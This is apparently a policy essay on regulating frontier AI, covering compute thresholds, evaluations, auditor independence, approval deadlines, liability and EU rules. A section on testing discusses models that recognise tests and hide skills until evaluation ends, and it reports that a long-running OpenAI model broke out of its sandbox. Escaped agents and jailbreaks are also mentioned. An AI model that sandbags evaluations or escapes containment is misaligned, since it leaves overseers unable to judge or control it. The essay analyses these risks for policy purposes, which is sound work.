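Laws usually define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, because a company can estimate that number before it starts. California's threshold is 10^26 operations and the EU's is 10^25. These thresholds become outdated because better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance, halving it about every eight months according to a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI. At that rate, two years after a law passes, a company could use an eighth of the computing power to match a model that was just over the threshold, and the law wouldn't cover the new model.

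A capability threshold follows the danger more closely, but someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rule applies. The executive order's threshold is also secret and covers only hacking, so it might not apply to a model that could help design a biological virus.

Tech Policy Press suggests that officials could keep their detailed tests classified but publish a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, so developers know whether to expect a review. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy proposals, proposes letting regulators update definitions faster than Congress can amend a statute. That would keep the definitions from becoming outdated but give officials more discretion, so a law should at least require them to announce changes in advance.

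Recursive self-improvement is harder to define than a frontier model. Lorica distinguishes an AI system that makes one limited improvement from one that improves the process for finding further improvements. A speed limit targets the second kind, but the two can look the same in a laboratory. For example, an agent that speeds up the software used to run experiments has done both.

A regulator may not need the definition, because it could require a safety evaluation whenever a company wants to use a new model to develop the next one, which is an observable event. Lorica finds this more practical than a ban, though he asks who would set the criteria. OpenAI has proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation measure recursive self-improvement, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Several years of such measurements would make it easier to write a sensible limit,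 but supporters of pacing doubt there is that much time.

### What if the model knows it is being tested?

A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over, so opponents conclude that approval would give people false confidence. Suppose, for example, that 5 of every 100 models companies submit are dangerous, and that the test wrongly fails 10 per cent of the safe ones.

| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
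|---|---|---|
| No test | 5 | 0 |
| 80% | 1 | 9.5 |
| 40% | 3 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 9.5 |

In the last row, the test is no better than choosing at random. In the third row, dangerous models pass the test more often than not, but it still prevents two of the five dangerous releases. It also holds back almost five safe models for each dangerous one it stops. That trade-off is worth accepting if the danger is a pandemic, but not if it is spam.

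Some tests are harder to fool than others. A model can't break into a simulated network without knowing how, so a positive result on a hacking test is strong evidence that it has the skill. A negative result is weaker evidence, because the model may be hiding the skill, and good behaviour during a test is the weakest. Evaluators can also watch a model doing ordinary work inside the company, which is how OpenAI discovered that its long-running model had broken out of its sandbox.

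UK AISI has said the science of evaluation is too immature for evaluators to certify that a system is safe, although they can check a company's claims about it. Approval could therefore mean only that the tests found no unacceptable danger, and the company would still have to monitor the model after release.

### Are the evaluators independent?

Government agencies will struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier models, as Lorica points out, so many proposals rely on private evaluators. Johnson (2026) says in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. Credit-rating agencies are a bad precedent, because they gave top grades to shaky mortgage securities before the financial crisis while the banks that issued the securities paid their fees.

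More than 100 researchers and others have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. They also say frontier companies should not own evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the evaluators' findings.

These conditions rule out the most obvious conflicts of interest but leave others. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many of the Forum's twelve member organisations share board members, founders and funding sources. Much of the funding comes from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned about existential risk from AI. The chief executive of one member used to advise OpenAI on policy.

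Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former nuclear plant safety engineer, has a more basic doubt. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), she and Sarah Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have together taken over decisions about acceptable risk that should be made democratically. On this view, an evaluator that takes no money from a company may still not be independent, because it judges the company by a standard they developed together.

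Constantin reports that David Sacks also questions METR's independence. But critics need to decide which way they think it is biased. Friends in the industry might make an evaluator too lenient, while funders who fear extinction might make it too strict. If both influences are real, they don't cancel out neatly, and the best protection is to use several evaluators with different backgrounds and publish their disagreements. The Forum also asks for this in its letter.

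There is good evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to pick and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment there that assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became more truthful and the plants polluted less. A frontier AI regulator could copy all three changes, but it would have fewer auditors to choose from, and deception is harder to measure than smoke.

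### Passing, deadlines and appeals

A regulator also has to decide what counts as safe enough, and it can't require perfection. Anthropic doubts that anyone can make a model immune to jailbreaks, the tricks that get round safeguards. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall Fable, the same standard applied to every model would halt almost all new releases. The company has an interest in a lenient standard, but it is probably right about this.

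Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that rates a jailbreak by four things: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the June technique would score very low on added ability. If a scale like this had been published, the Commerce Department and Anthropic would at least have been arguing about the same question.

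AEI, a free-market think tank, argues that standards should emerge from practitioners' experience, not from a licensing office. Practitioners did write the draft scale, but they are among the largest companies in the industry, and they wrote it after the government had shut a model down. ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, would let companies write their own safety plans but have the federal government define the minimum that counts as adequate, which would use the companies' knowledge without letting them set the standard for judging their own plans.

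A deadline is useful only if the agency has enough staff to meet it. Suppose it reviews models one at a time and can complete *μ* reviews a year, while companies submit *λ* models at irregular intervals. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from submission to decision is

1/(*μ* − *λ*) years.

An agency that can handle 12 models a year takes two months on average to review each one if it receives 6 a year. If it receives 10, it takes six months, even though it still has spare capacity. Doubling its speed would cut that to 26 days. Money is therefore one of the best protections against delay, but the executive order relies on existing budgets, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes.

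The law must also specify what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. When the agency is overloaded, automatic approval will let dangerous models through, while automatic refusal will hold back safe ones. A reasonable compromise is to approve by default but let the agency ask a court for one short extension.

Appeals also have to be quick, since rivals may overtake a company's model if winning takes nine months. A company can't answer an accusation it hasn't seen, which was Anthropic's position on 12 June. Some evidence about hacking or weapons must stay secret, but an agency can show it to a judge and to company staff with security clearance. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing of weights should carry the protections courts demand for speech, whether or not weights are speech.

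Each of the five tasks is possible, but a system that did them all well would need money, scarce experts and a government willing to limit its own power. An opponent can reasonably doubt that the United States would get such a system.

### What liability can do

Sacks thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies, and he objects to an approval process that would replace liability. Liability has advantages over approval. A developer knows its model better than any official, and if it has to pay for the harm the model causes, it has a reason to use that knowledge. Developers also don't have to wait for approval before releasing a model, and liability covers dangers that test designers never thought of.

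Sacks is right to worry that an approval system could weaken liability. Losing the legal defence that came with FDA clearance may have made some medical-device makers more careful. Congress can avoid the problem by stating in law that approval is not a defence in court.

The incentive works like this. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and lowers the chance of a harm *H* by *Δp*. The company has assets *A*, and *t* is the chance that victims can trace the harm to it and win. Looking only at its legal risk, the company takes the precaution if

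*Δp* × *t* × min(*H*, *A*) > *c*.

Society would want it to do so whenever *Δp* × *H* > *c*. The two conditions are the same if the company can pay damages in full and victims always win their claims. The table shows how they differ otherwise, for a month of extra tests that costs $50 million and lowers the chance of harm from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

| Harm | Company's assets | Chance that victims win | Value of the tests to society | Value to the company |
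|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $100 billion | 100% | $100 million | $100 million |
| $20 billion | $5 billion | 100% | $100 million | $25 million |
| $20 billion | $100 billion | 25% | $100 million | $25 million |
| $2 trillion | $100 billion | 100% | $10 billion | $500 million |

In the second and third rows, the company skips tests that are worth twice their cost. In the last row it runs them, because even a fraction of its liability is a large sum. But it would refuse any precaution costing more than $500 million, such as a long delay, even though society would gain up to $10 billion. Liability can therefore make a rich company careful about catastrophes, but not nearly careful enough. It has less effect on a small developer with few assets.

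Tracing harm to a model is often difficult. If a hospital's AI assistant gives a fatal dose, Lorica asks, is the fault in the model or in the product that another company built on it? A criminal may use several models and leave no record of which one helped. With open weights, the developer has no logs.

Compensation can't repair every harm. It doesn't bring back people killed in a pandemic, and no court would be left to award it after human extinction. As a partial remedy, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed awarding extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes. A company whose AI agents broke into one network would then pay for the risk it took as well as for the damage. This would give companies more reason to be careful, but only if smaller accidents happen before a catastrophe and juries can estimate how much worse they might have been.

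The effect of liability also depends on the company's own estimate of the risk. A chief executive who believes there is no chance of a catastrophe will spend nothing to avoid being sued over one. Mandatory insurance would replace his estimate with an insurer's, but Lorica doubts that insurers can price a risk with so little history.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works better when companies know more than regulators and when a regulatory system is expensive to run. Regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm they cause or would probably escape a lawsuit. All four conditions hold for frontier AI to some degree, which supports Amodei's view that it needs both regulation and liability. American law already combines the two for nuclear power. A reactor operator needs a licence and must carry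 insurance, and since 1957 the law has capped what the industry would owe after an accident.

Amodei would let the government block a model over four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. But damages for these four risks are the most likely to exceed what a company can pay or to come too late. For bad medical advice or a faulty contract, liability is probably enough, and an approval office would add little except delay.

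### Europe's new rules

Constantin argues that Europe has already chosen Sacks's approach, because the EU will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, victims must show that a product was defective and harmed them, but not that its maker was careless. The new Product Liability Directive also addresses part of the tracing problem, because courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof too difficult.

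But the directive leaves large gaps for frontier AI. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, or damage to private property or data, so Hugging Face couldn't have used it against OpenAI, and a bank couldn't use it after a cyberattack. Free open-source software is exempt if the developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. Unless a member state decides otherwise, a company can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Companies are likely to argue this often when a new model behaves in surprising ways.

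The EU uses liability in addition to regulation. The directive applies alongside the AI Act, which puts safety duties directly on the developers of the largest models. Europe is therefore a better example of Amodei's position than of Sacks's.

### Restraint, rules on use and resilience

Voluntary restraint, Sacks's other suggestion, is quick and needs no new officials. But competition discourages it, as the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* point out. The companies that restrain themselves are also likely to be the ones already worried, while the greatest danger may come from one that isn't. Voluntary disclosure has the same weakness. After this year's incidents with escaped agents, Mackenzie Arnold of the legal institute LawAI called companies' voluntary reports insufficient and asked for mandatory ones.

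Many opponents would rather regulate what people do with AI. This works well where a hospital, a bank or an employer stands between the model and the person it might harm, because that organisation can lose its licence and has a regulator that knows the field. It works badly against criminals, who already ignore the laws on hacking. It doesn't cover accidents inside a laboratory, since no customer is using the model.

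Investing in resilience helps against every model, including stolen and Chinese ones. The executive order tells agencies to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. These measures may be the order's most useful part. But the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in next year's budget. Repairs also take time, so resilience works better alongside a delay than as a substitute for one.
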